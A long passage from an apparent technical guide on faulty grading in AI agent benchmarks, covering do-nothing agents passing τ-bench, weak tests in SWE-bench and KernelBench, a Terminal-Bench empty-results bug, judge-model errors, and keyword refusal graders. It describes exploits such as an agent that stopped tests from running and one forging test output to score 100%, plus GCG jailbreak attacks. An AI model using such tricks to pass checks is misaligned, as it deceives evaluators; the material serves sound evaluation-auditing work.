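τ-bench uses this rule when the agent has to tell the customer something. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that replies with the entire database passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. An agent that does nothing passes 38% and 6%, for a different reason explained below, so printing everything gains 2 points and 3.6 points. Short keys are also easy to match by accident. If the expected text is "4", the reply "I found 14 flights" contains it.

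WebArena, the benchmark with its own copies of websites, also accepted a matching answer even when irrelevant material surrounded it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this fault and mistakes by WebArena's judging model together overstated results by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

One repair is to have the agent put its answer in a separate field and compare only that field:

```
# before
passed = key in reply

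# after
passed = normalise(reply.final_answer) == normalise(key)
```

The new rule fails an agent that lists everything. It also brings back the difficulty with mathematics answers described earlier, because `normalise` has to recognise every acceptable way of writing the answer.

### Comparing final states

In most τ-bench tasks, the agent has to change a database, for example by moving a customer to another flight. The harness applies the reference actions to a fresh copy of the database and compares it with the agent's final database, so the agent can use any sequence of actions that leads to the right result.

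In 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database.

```
passed = (database_after == expected_database)
# for a forbidden request, expected_database is the original database
```

An agent that does nothing passes all 19 tasks, because the grader passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, just as a stub that always returns 1 would. The agent doesn't have to look up the ticket, apply the rule or tell the customer anything, and one that crashes on its first turn could pass too. The grader does fail an agent that makes the forbidden change, which a stub would not, so these tasks still measure restraint.

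The 38% is therefore the score of an agent with no ability, and it does not measure how much τ-bench overstates a capable agent's score. A capable agent may pass the same tasks by checking the ticket and refusing the request, but the database ends up the same in both cases.

The GPT-4o score of 35% mentioned at the start comes from the original τ-bench paper. The *τ-bench* repository's leaderboard also lists a GPT-4o agent at 42.0%, so the do-nothing agent does not beat every GPT-4o result, but it does beat some newer models. Kapoor and colleagues measured 30% for GPT-5 and 10% for DeepSeek R1 on the same 50 tasks with a general-purpose scaffold. DeepSeek R1 passed only five tasks, so it failed at least 14 of the 19 it could have passed by doing nothing.

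### What later versions of τ-bench changed

*τ²-Bench* (2025) divided success criteria into four kinds: the state of the environment, the information the agent must give, the actions it must take, and plain-language statements about the conversation. Any of the last three could catch an agent that does nothing, if that criterion counts towards the score.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran known right and wrong attempts through the graders of several benchmarks. It found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. None of the 24 scores the agent's actions, and no τ²-bench task scores the ordinary-language statements. Only one of the 24 requires the agent to give any information, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks on the other 23. That is 46% of the 50 airline tasks, more than in the original version.

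Repairs to the answer key may have contributed to the increase. State comparison can also fail defensible work. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) gives the example of a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy lets the agent offer a travel certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one run, GPT-5 took this to mean that a change had to come first, so it changed the flights and then sent a certificate for $150, the amount in the reference solution. It scored zero because the reference solution did not change the flights.

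Cao found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks depended on a gap or ambiguity of this kind. Without those tasks, GPT-5's score rises from 60.0% to 64.5%, while the scores of Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each rise by less than a point. GPT-5's lead over Kimi therefore grows from 12.5 points to 16.2.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the announcement of the next version, mentions corrections contributed by users. Cao compared the code and found changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven ambiguous ones, but none to the policy. In two tasks about delayed flights, the customer now refuses to change or cancel, and the answer key no longer includes a certificate. These edits make clear what the agent should do, but they also make an unchanged database the right outcome. Zhang and colleagues' set includes banking tasks, which suggests that they tested the code after these changes.

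Cao argues for fixing the policy instead of repairing individual tasks, because a clearer rule would also cover future tasks. The repairs conflict on whether an agent may upgrade a basic ticket to make it changeable. In one task the customer now asks for the upgrade, and in another the customer refuses it.

Others have made cleaner versions of τ-bench. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page describes a set that keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks, after dropping those with problems such as wrong answer keys, policy conflicts and ambiguous wording. *SABER* (2025) released a corrected set called τ-Bench Verified because annotation errors had lowered scores. Removing wrong keys helps agents that had failed unfairly, but it does not by itself stop an agent that does nothing from passing.

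To stop that, the grader needs evidence that the agent did the job:

```
passed = (database_after == expected_database
          and agent_looked_up(ticket)
          and agent_explained_refusal(messages))
```

The second condition is easy to check in the transcript. Checking the third requires text matching or a judging model, which introduces that method's errors.

State comparison also passes some attempts that are nearly correct. Zhang and colleagues removed one step from a reference solution, or slightly changed one of its values, and ran the result. On 33 of the 146 airline and banking tasks, the grader rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one of these near-misses. On those tasks, it rejected only 53% of the near-misses on average.

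### Program tests that try too few inputs

A grader for code usually passes a program that gives the right output on every test, even if the program would fail on inputs that the tests leave out.

KernelBench compared each kernel's output with that of a trusted version on random inputs. The values changed from test to test, but the shape and memory layout never did. For some tasks the correct output was the same whatever the values were, so a kernel could pass while ignoring its input. For example, relu(x − 2) subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with 0. If every x lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0, and a kernel that only returns zeros passes. Another task took the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/n.

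Zhu and colleagues sampled three kernels for each task in KernelBench's first level. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws in the kernels and write new tests, which they checked by hand. They ran the tests on the kernels from Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. One faulty kernel read uninitialised memory whenever it had more threads (parallel workers) than data elements.

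The overstatement may be smaller for models that write each kernel only once, because Sakana's system built new kernels from ones that had already passed. The fix is to vary the shapes and layouts of the test inputs as well as their values, and to choose inputs that have different correct answers.

SWE-bench uses tests from real software projects, whose developers wrote them to check their own fixes, not every fix an agent might try. In one task, a plotting library failed to fit a curve when some data were missing. A patch from IBM's SWE-1.0 agent deleted missing values from the x and y columns separately, which mismatches the data when x and y are missing from different rows. The patch passed because the test blanked out the same rows in both columns.

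Suppose that x is 1, 2, missing, 4 and y is 10, missing, 30, 40. The right fix keeps only the first and last rows. IBM's patch shortens x to 1, 2, 4 and y to 10, 30, 40, so it pairs the 2 with the 30 and fits a curve through a point that is not in the data. If one column has more missing values than the other, the patch stops with an error.

UTBoost, by Yu and colleagues, generated additional tests for SWE-bench to expose wrong patches that passed the original tests. According to Zhu and colleagues, it found that agents had passed with wrong patches on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (26 of 500) and 7.7% of those in a smaller set, SWE-bench Lite. This made 24% of the top 50 places on the Verified leaderboard incorrect. An appendix to Zhu and colleagues' paper gives the share of incorrect places as 40.9% for Verified and 24.4% for Lite, apparently with the two figures swapped. Scores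 were overstated by only about 2% on average, but many entries were so close together that this changed their order.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a model read each passing attempt and write tests for requirements the attempt seemed to miss, whereas UTBoost wrote its tests before looking at any particular attempt. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and a second model agreed that the task description required the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

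One of the rejected patches was for a task that required one compressed file to be smaller than another, and the official test checked only the size. The patch cut bytes off the end of the file, which made it small enough but unreadable.

Three of the five benchmarks were recent, and their developers had set out to avoid weak tests. However, the audit covered only passing runs, so it could lower the success rate but not raise it. Its verdicts also depend on how language models interpret each task description.

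### An empty list of test results

Good tests are useless if the harness misreads their results. Many harnesses run the tests, capture the text they print and search it for words such as "PASSED". The older program for running Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, then made a decision equivalent to this:

```
results = read_results(log)
if results is None:
    passed = False
else:
    passed = all(result == PASSED for result in results)
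```

In Python, `all` returns true for an empty list because the list contains no false items. A task therefore passed if the harness found the heading of the test summary but no results under it.

*Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, an April 2026 post on a security blog, describes this fault. The blogger built an agent that kept the tests from running and left an empty summary. It passed all ten tasks tried, whatever the small language model inside it did. The fault affected only runs with an empty list of results, so reports that it gave every submission full marks are overstated. The post identifies no leaderboard entry that benefited. A run with no cheating could also trigger the fault if the tests broke in a way that produced only the heading.

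The same code counted skipped tests as passes, so a test that was skipped because a software package was missing could still earn credit. It did the same for tests marked as expected to fail. If two tests in different files had the same name, it kept only the later result, so a pass could overwrite a failure.

The post's remedy is to move to Harbor, the newer framework from the same team, which reads a score from a file instead of searching printed text. The blogger did not audit Harbor. In the old program, comparing the results with a list of expected tests would close the main gap:

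```
passed = (names(results) == expected_tests
          and all(result == PASSED for result in results))
```

This check still assumes that the log has not been falsified. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. All three benchmarks ran the tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could alter, then accepted the printed results without verifying them. Adding more tests would not have helped, because the exploit controlled the reported results.

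### Security patches that stop only the known crash

In security repair tests, an agent must fix a known flaw in a program. The grader often runs a single input that used to crash the program, known as a proof of concept, and passes the patch if the crash no longer happens. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench under the benchmark's original checks. The paper warns that the model may have memorized the official patches, and that a patch can suppress one crash without being sound.

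In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) measured how much a stricter grader would change vulnerability patching scores. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and graded each patch twice, once by replaying the crashing input ten times and once by running the tests that the project's maintainers had added with their own fix.

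| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the maintainers' tests | Stops the crash but fails those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 38 patches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 41 patches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 33 patches |

From the first model to the last, the stricter score rose 16.9 points and the crash score rose 12.5. Le and colleagues write that the stricter score improved much more slowly than the crash score, but that is true only of the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5. About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash still failed the maintainers' tests.

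A bug in the PHP programming language illustrates such a failure. PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of numbers between two limits, crashed when one limit was itself a list. The maintainers' patch corrected how the function classifies its inputs by type. Another plausible patch raises an error at the point of the crash unless both limits are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the project's older tests, but the second rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, even though PHP should accept a number together with a number written as text.

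The second patch closes the security hole but breaks a working feature. Someone measuring how many holes a model can close would call it a partial success, while a maintainer would probably reject it. Le and colleagues recommend publishing the two rates separately, which serves both readers.

### Judging models

A judging model can recognise a right answer even when it is worded unexpectedly, which the other methods handle badly. The harness gives the model the task, the agent's work and usually a reference answer or a list of criteria, then reads its verdict.

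In one WebArena task, the agent must work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. One agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge passed it. WebArena also has impossible tasks, for which the correct reply is "N/A". The judge accepted an empty reply to these, so an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the benchmark, much as in τ-bench.

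Zhang and colleagues more systematically tested the judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tool-use tasks. The judge is a single model that checks the answers to every task against lists of factual claims, and its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%. For all 500 tasks, the researchers gave the judge answers that they already knew it should accept or reject.

| What the judge received | What it should have done | Tasks where it did not |
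|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Accept every claim | 25 |
| A correct paraphrase | Accept it | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | Accept them | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | Reject them | 40 |
| The same input twice | Give the same verdict | 72 |

The judge ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, and still changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Repeating each judgment and taking the majority verdict would reduce this instability, but it would not fix mistakes the judge makes every time.

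Code can do some of the judge's work more reliably:

```
if reply is empty:
    result = "no answer"
else if the key is a number:
    passed = abs(answer - key) <= 0.05 * abs(key)
else:
    passed = ask_judge(reply, key)
```

For the remaining cases, testers need to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human verdicts. This comparison gives the false pass and false fail rates needed for the correction formula in the first section.

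### What a stricter grader costs

Adding tests or narrowing the rules of a grader that accepts wrong work can also make it reject good work that its developer did not foresee. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject a valid solution.

Tests written from the reference solution are especially likely to reject correct work, because that solution includes choices the task left open, such as the wording of an error message, as well as everything the task requires. Yao and colleagues note that when an earlier project, PatchDiff, reviewed patches that behaved differently from the reference, the review confirmed only 28.6% as wrong and was inconclusive for most of the others. Yao and colleagues therefore based their tests on the task description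 and used the reference solution only to check that each test was fair.

The same benchmark can contain both kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues had a model inspect the graders of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks. For 27 tasks, they confirmed by running an example that the grader accepted wrong work or rejected right work. One grader searched an analysis script for five patterns without running it, so it passed a solution that had replaced patients' survival times with random numbers. Another gave zero to a script written in the standard syntax of SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on shared computers.

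A new grader written by a model can stop accepting wrong work but start rejecting right work. Zhang and colleagues used their own system with the model GLM-5.2 to write new graders for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. These graders rejected 97% of the do-nothing attempts and 89% of the damaged solutions that the official tests reject, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

The formula for faulty graders shows roughly when a strict grader is better than a lenient one. For example, a lenient grader might accept 10% of wrong attempts and reject 2% of right ones, while a strict grader might accept 1% of wrong attempts and reject 15% of right ones.

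| True pass rate | Lenient grader reports | Strict grader reports |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36.4% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

The strict grader is closer to the truth for the weaker model. For the stronger model, the strict grader is off by more than 13 points, while the lenient grader is off by less than one. So developers who tightened a benchmark's grader when models were weak may need to loosen it as models improve.

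Some unfair rejections are easy to prevent. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed a flaw in a web framework and updated a test to cover the fix, but the maintainers' patch changed the same test file. The two sets of edits conflicted when the harness tried to add the maintainers' tests, so the tests never ran and the harness recorded a failed patch. Such conflicts occurred in up to about 32% of cases in a full run. The harness now restores the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests. Le and colleagues also advise recording "the tests could not be added" as a harness fault, separately from "the tests failed".

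## How crashes, empty replies and misread refusals are counted

Some runs can't be graded because a server crashes, the model returns an empty reply, time runs out, or the judging model never responds. The harness still has to record something, often a default that nobody has examined.

### What a failed run is worth

According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scorer in Inspect can do one of three things. It can return a verdict, which counts towards the score. It can raise an error, in which case the run's settings determine whether to retry the task or stop the evaluation. Or it can mark the task as unscored, which removes it from the average but keeps a count of such tasks.

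The choice can matter even when few runs lack a verdict. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks pass, 32 fail and 8 have no verdict. The score is 60% if the missing verdicts count as failures, 65.2% if the harness drops them and 68% if they count as passes. *Exception Handling*, part of the documentation for the evaluation library MASEval, recommends counting agent errors as failures and dropping infrastructure errors. This is fair if the harness can tell the two apart. An agent that fills up the disk may crash the environment, and dropping that run would hide the agent's mistake.

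By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, as UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* explains, but developers can set it to tolerate some or all errors. Another setting, described in UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, grades a crashed task from whatever state it had reached, once any retries have run out. In a hacking exercise, an agent that found the secret before the crash would get credit, but one that was a step away from finding it would probably be marked as failing, even if the harness caused the crash.

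A harness can also give a default score of zero to tasks it cannot grade. Fetanat's earlier scorer could not process the tests for eleven HumanEval problems, so it gave every answer to them zero. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model scored 41.57% under that scorer and 44.18% under the repaired harness. The difference equals 11 of the 421 problems, so the default probably accounts for all of it.

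### A verdict lost between two languages

*Position* describes a worse default in a 3,700-line harness for comparing agents on machine-learning research tasks. The harness had one part written in Python and another in Go. A parameter's default value in one language hid the verdict computed in the other, so the database recorded every script failure as a success.

The paper does not identify the parameter, but a fault of this kind needs only a few lines:

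```
# one program works out the verdict
verdict = check(script)              # "failed"
send(run_id, score)                  # the verdict is left out

# the other program stores it
function store(run_id, score, verdict = "success"):
    database.save(run_id, score, verdict)
```

Each half looks reasonable on its own, because the first computes the right verdict and the second stores whatever it receives. Unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time, could pass for both. In the real harness, integration tests, which run several pieces together, also missed the bug, as did inspection of the output. The developers found it only through a forensic analysis of the database.

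The paper is one team's account of one harness, and it gives no corrected scores, so the size of the error is unknown. The team also wrongly suspected the harness when scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best published result. The scores were limited because the language model always chose the same embedding model (a component that turns text into numbers).

### Why a broken run can look safe

Like the broken tools described earlier, a crash can stop an agent before it does harm. If a safety test counts every run without a harmful action as safe, such a crash makes the agent look safer.

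Suppose a model would behave unsafely in 20 of 100 runs, but 25 runs crash before anything harmful happens. If the crashes are random, they remove about 5 of the unsafe runs and leave 15. Counting the crashed runs as safe then gives an unsafe rate of 15%. The last column of the table shows the result if the crashes remove 10 of the unsafe runs instead, perhaps because harmful tasks take more steps and have more chances to fail.

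| Treatment of the 25 crashed runs | Unsafe rate, random crashes | Unsafe rate, crashes that hit unsafe runs more often |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 15% | 10% |
| Drop | 20% | 13.3% |
| Count as unsafe | 40% | 35% |

Dropping the crashed runs gives the right answer only if the crashes are unrelated to the model's behaviour. Counting them as unsafe avoids false reassurance, but it can make a safe model look dangerous if the harness is unreliable.

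In a joint report on data leaks with its Korean counterpart, Singapore AISI (2026) recommends evaluating capability and safety separately, because an agent can complete a task and still share private data with the wrong people. Separate measures also help readers notice broken runs. An agent that fails to open a file cannot leak it, so readers who see a high safety rate next to a low completion rate could suspect that some runs were safe only because they failed.

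Tests of resistance to attack have a similar weakness, since a broken attack makes the model look robust. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines GCG, a method that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The search aims for a particular opening to the model's reply. If the attack code misplaces a space in that opening, the search wastes effort on an opening the model is unlikely to produce. This mistake reduced the attack success rate against a Llama 2 model by 28%, and it would not have been visible in the printed text.

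Beyer and colleagues also attacked Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of GCG that a careful researcher might have written. With a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the chat template (the code that formats a conversation for the model) and the numerical precision. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. Some of the variation between 71% and 85% could be chance, because safety datasets are small. With 75 successes on 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

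Faulty attack code can also make a model look easier to attack than it is. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used versions of the GCG attack often failed to exclude special tokens and other text that a real user could not send. An attack that relies on such text may succeed in the test but would be impossible in practice.

### Dropping unreadable replies or counting them as unsafe

*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports its multiple-choice results twice, once counting unreadable replies as unsafe and once dropping them. The choice reverses a finding for Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares direct calls with ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

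| Gemini 3 Pro | Unreadable replies | Safe, if unreadable replies count as unsafe | Safe, if they are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 1.0% | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| ReAct | 3.4% | 91.8% | 95.0% |

ReAct lowered safety by 1.6 points under the first rule and raised it by 0.6 under the second (calculated before rounding). For Llama 4, ReAct reduced the share of unreadable replies from 1.7% to 0.1%. Llama 4's apparent safety gain was 3.0 points when unreadable replies were counted as unsafe and 2.0 when they were dropped, so about a third of the 3.0-point gain came from replies becoming readable.

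A company that plans to use Gemini with this scaffold may want the first figure, since an unreadable reply is a failure for its users. The second is more useful for judging whether ReAct makes Gemini more biased or less truthful. The first figure may also include failures caused by the harness rather than the model. In the ReAct runs on BBQ through OpenRouter, 38 of 335 final calls used at least 1,000 tokens, close to the limit of 1,024 that the study had set by mistake. Some of those replies may have been cut off before the answer.

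The study's main analysis excluded 625 empty replies, 519 of which had reached the output limit, but marked replies that contained text and no readable answer as incorrect. A model was therefore penalized if the limit cut it off halfway through a sentence, but not if it reached the limit before producing any visible text. Gringras discloses these rules and recommends that evaluators publish two sets of results, one counting unreadable replies as unsafe and one leaving them out.

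### Searching for refusals by keyword

A harness can also misread a complete reply. Many safety tests have to decide whether a model refused a request, and the cheapest way is to search for typical phrases:

```
REFUSALS = ["I cannot", "I'm not able to", "I won't"]

function attack_succeeded(reply):
    for phrase in REFUSALS:
        if phrase in reply:
            return True if False else False
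    return True
```

The line inside the loop is a roundabout way of writing `return False`. An empty reply or an error message contains none of the phrases, so this function counts it as a successful attack, and a broken run makes the model look unsafe. The function also misses "I will not help with that", as well as "I’m not able to" if the reply has a curly apostrophe and the list has a straight one. A reply that starts with "I cannot recommend this, but here are the steps" counts as a refusal.

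An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a keyword method to score refusals, contrary to its registered plan. Gringras later had a judging model score all 11,622 responses and compared the two using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of cases on which two graders agree and e is the share expected by chance. If each grader calls 80% of replies safe, they will agree on 68% by chance, so actual agreement of 79% gives a kappa of only 0.34. Gringras's two methods had a kappa of 0.35.

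He then checked five exploratory findings with both methods. Four of them have simple numerical results:

| Finding | Keywords | Judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in needless refusals with map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in a three-way measure of agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Information leaks in calls that handle part of a request | 39.3% | 4.4% |

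Only the first finding held up fully, while the fifth, a division of models into three types, held up in part. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five findings. Gringras attributes the errors to long reasoning by agents, which the keyword method misclassified as partial compliance.

The judging model is better evidence, though imperfect. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with it on 94.7% of 3,451 sampled verdicts. GPT-5.2 agreed with it less, with a kappa of 0.49, on a sample of 50 responses skewed toward longer replies.

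### A project that reversed its own result

Failure-First, a project that tests AI systems against attacks, published a similar correction in 2026. It had tested whether safety instructions in the system prompt protect three models from ten attacks. It ran every attack on every model under four conditions, one with no instructions and three with different kinds of instructions, for 30 runs per condition and 120 in total. Keyword grading showed little benefit, so the project concluded that simple instructions did not work on permissive models. It then regraded the runs with Claude Haiku 4.5.

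| Instructions | Attacks that succeeded, keywords | Attacks that succeeded, language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| One line | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Five rules | 40.0% | 3.3% |
| How to detect attacks | 30.0% | 6.7% |

The keyword grader overcounted successful attacks by 5 runs out of 30 without instructions and by 10 with the one-line instruction. Models with safety instructions tended to discuss the attack at length before refusing, and the grader counted the discussion as compliance. Some attacks required a reply in JSON, a structured data format, and models sometimes refused with valid JSON that set the action to "refuse". The grader counted these refusals as compliance too. An error that grows with the treatment being tested is especially damaging because it can cancel out a real effect.

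Failure-First withdrew three claims: that simple instructions had no effect on permissive models, that attacks demanding a fixed format defeated every defence, and that one kind of instruction could make emotional manipulation more effective. The regrading shows that the first claim was unsupported, but it is only weak evidence that simple instructions do have an effect, and the size of any benefit remains uncertain. On the permissive model, the regraded success rate was 10% without instructions, 10% with the one-line instruction and 0% with the five rules. With ten runs in each group, that is a difference of one run. Failure-First acknowledges that no pairwise comparison was statistically significant after correction.

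Failure-First's figures show that keyword graders can understate attack success rates, although the project also suggests that they inflate published rates by a factor of two or three. In its paper *When Your Safety Evaluator Is Wrong*, keywords gave a success rate of 84% for attacks on Codex GPT-5.2, while a language model gave 42.1%. For Claude, the figures were 4% and 30.4%. If the language model was right, the keywords missed successful attacks in at least 27% of the Claude replies they classed as safe. A related report from the project found that the share of false alarms among flagged replies ranged from 0% to 100% across models, so no single correction would work for all models.

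Failure-First's *When Your Safety Grader Is Wrong* reports another grading error, this one involving the language-model method that replaced keywords.

### Changing the grader in a security scanner

Garak is a widely used program that sends attacks to a language model and reports how many succeed. About 82% of its built-in graders use fixed rules. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 replies that three models gave to 25 kinds of attack. They graded each reply with both Garak's graders and Grok-4.1.

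The two grading methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies for 22 of the 25 kinds of attack, and on more than half of replies for six of them. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97%. The attacks and replies were identical, so all of the disagreement came from the graders.

To estimate which method was right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the replies for the 22 unstable kinds of attack. Garak's graders matched its verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89%. These figures measure agreement with another language model, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. The first author also labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them.

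For attacks that try to get a model to accept a false claim, Garak's grader matched GPT-5.2's verdicts only 2% of the time. Reversing its verdicts would have raised agreement to 98%, which suggests that the two graders used different criteria for success.

Fixed rules still did better on four of the 22 kinds of attack. They work well for tasks such as checking whether a reply contains a particular string. Replacing 17 of the 22 graders gave the highest overall accuracy, 89.9%, while replacing all of them gave 89.3%.

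Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of grader can shift a reported attack rate by up to 33 points in either direction. They base this range on the share of verdicts that differ, so the actual shift is smaller if some differences raise the rate and others lower it.

### Requiring a signal that the tests finished

For program tests, a harness can avoid false passes from crashes by requiring positive evidence that the tests ran to the end. Fetanat's repaired harness, which he used in his replay study, works this way:

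```
run(submission)
run(tests)                  # stops here if a test fails
send(success_signal)

passed = harness_received(success_signal)
```

A crash, a timeout or an early exit prevents the signal, so none of them can count as a pass. Before running the submitted program, the harness also saves its own copy of the function that writes the result, which makes it harder for the program to interfere. Fetanat tried programs that returned nothing, exited normally or forged the signal, and the harness failed them all. He warns that these precautions would not stop a determined attack.

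The study included 70,239 answers that contained no code or code that Python could not parse, and the harness credited none of them. This is limited evidence that the harness works, because Python cannot run a program it cannot parse, and the previous scorer had not credited any of these answers either. The programs that exited normally or forged the signal were a harder test.

A judging model lacks this protection because it reads the code without running it. The judge approved about 60% of the invalid answers, almost all of which came from two trained versions of a Qwen model. For one of those versions, the judge accepted at least one of 128 answers on 96.4% of the problems. Requiring the accepted answer to parse lowered this to 66.5%, and running the tests lowered it to 28.3%.

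Treating a missing signal as a failure is reasonable in a test of useful skills, where it can only lower the score. In a test of dangerous skills, the same rule could hide an ability, and in a test of harmful behaviour it could make a crash look like restraint. There, the harness should require evidence before it records a run as safe:

```
if harm_found:
    result = "unsafe"
else if run_finished and tools_worked and grader_finished:
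    result = "safe"
else:
    result = "no verdict"
```

A run that causes harm before crashing still counts as unsafe, but one that crashes without causing harm now gets no verdict instead of counting as safe. The tester can then publish the share of unsafe runs and the share with no verdict. In the earlier example with random crashes, these are 15% and 25%, so the true unsafe rate is between 15% and 40% if the other verdicts are right. A range that wide is a reason to repair the harness and repeat the runs.

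## Finding faults by reading and searching the code

Several of the faults in earlier sections were visible in the code before anyone ran a model. A reader could have noticed that nothing in Fetanat's scorer called `check()`, or that Gringras's first BBQ loader copied the question but left out the answer options. Reading takes only time, so it is a sensible first check. But a harness can have thousands of lines, most of which don't affect the score.

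### Working back from the published number

An auditor can find the code that determines a score by starting at the line that prints it and working backwards. That line reads verdicts from a file or database. A function wrote them there after getting them from a grader, which took an answer from the model's reply. At each step the auditor notes the input, the output, and what happens if the input is missing. In the harness whose database recorded every script failure as a success, this would have meant comparing the verdict one program computed with the verdict the other stored.

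The auditor also needs the settings of the published run. A debug switch does no harm if it was off, and the auditor can't tell from the code alone whether it was. Gringras's limit of 1,024 tokens came from a configuration error, not from a mistake in the scoring code.

Working backwards follows the main route and can miss side branches, such as the code that runs only after an error. Text searches over the whole harness help to find those. For a harness in Python, five commands cover the usual suspects:

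```
grep -rnE "TODO|FIXME|placeholder|NotImplemented" harness/
grep -rnE "return (True|False|None|[0-9.]+) *(#|$)" harness/
grep -rniE "mock|stub|fake|dummy" harness/ --exclude-dir=tests
grep -rnE -A3 "except" harness/
grep -rniE "sample|default|fallback" harness/
```

The searches cover marks of unfinished work, functions that return a fixed value, mocks outside the test folder, error handlers (with the three lines after each), and default values. The search for default values misses the most. In Python, `reply.get("rating", 3)` supplies a 3 whenever the rating is missing, but it contains none of the words in the search pattern, so it needs a separate search.

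### A worked audit

The following harness tests whether agents can buy the right item within a budget. It has three faults of the kind these searches target.

```
 1  from mocks import MockShop
 2
 3  function load_tasks(path):
 4      if exists(path):
 5          return read(path)
 6      return SAMPLE_TASKS
 7
 8  function within_budget(order, task):
 9      # TODO: compare the total with the budget
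10      return true
11
12  function grade(task, agent):
13      shop = MockShop(task.stock)
14      agent.run(task.prompt, shop)
15      order = shop.last_order()
16      right_item = true
17      try:
18          right_item = (order.item == task.item)
19      on any error:
20          do nothing
21      return right_item and within_budget(order, task)
22
23  tasks = load_tasks("data/tasks.json")
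24  print average of grade(task, agent) over tasks
```

| Search | Lines found | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished work | 9 | Nobody wrote the budget check |
| Fixed return values | 10 | The same fault |
| Mocks outside the test folder | 1, 13 | False alarm |
| Error handlers | 19–20 | The grader ignores an error and keeps an earlier value |
| Default values | 6 | Invented tasks replace a missing file |

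The second search would find the budget stub even if the developer had deleted the comment. When the agent buys nothing, there is no order, so reading the order's item causes an error. The error handler ignores the error, and `right_item` keeps the value that line 16 gave it. The budget check also always passes, so an agent that buys nothing gets full marks. An agent that buys the wrong item still fails, so scores differ between models and look normal.

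Line 6 causes a problem only if the task file was missing during the run. The auditor can't tell from the code whether it was, so they have to compare the tasks in the saved results with those in the real file.

The mock is legitimate because the evaluation is meant to take place in a simulated shop. The auditor can dismiss the alarm after checking that the published description mentions the simulation, but should still read the mock's code, since a legitimate mock can contain bugs. LiveCodeBench's simulated input stream also belonged in its harness, but it caused correct programs to fail.

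The searches miss a fourth fault, on line 15. The grader checks only the last order, so an agent that buys ten wrong items and then the right one passes. The line is complete, but the developer didn't think of an agent that orders more than once.

Published benchmarks contain faults much like the first three. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading function of FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of practical field work. The function gave full marks if the last message came from the AI assistant, whatever the message contained. This is one of the closest documented cases to a literal stub. The search above for fixed return values would miss it because the function returns four values at once and the pattern expects only one. Changing the pattern to allow a comma after the first value would catch it.

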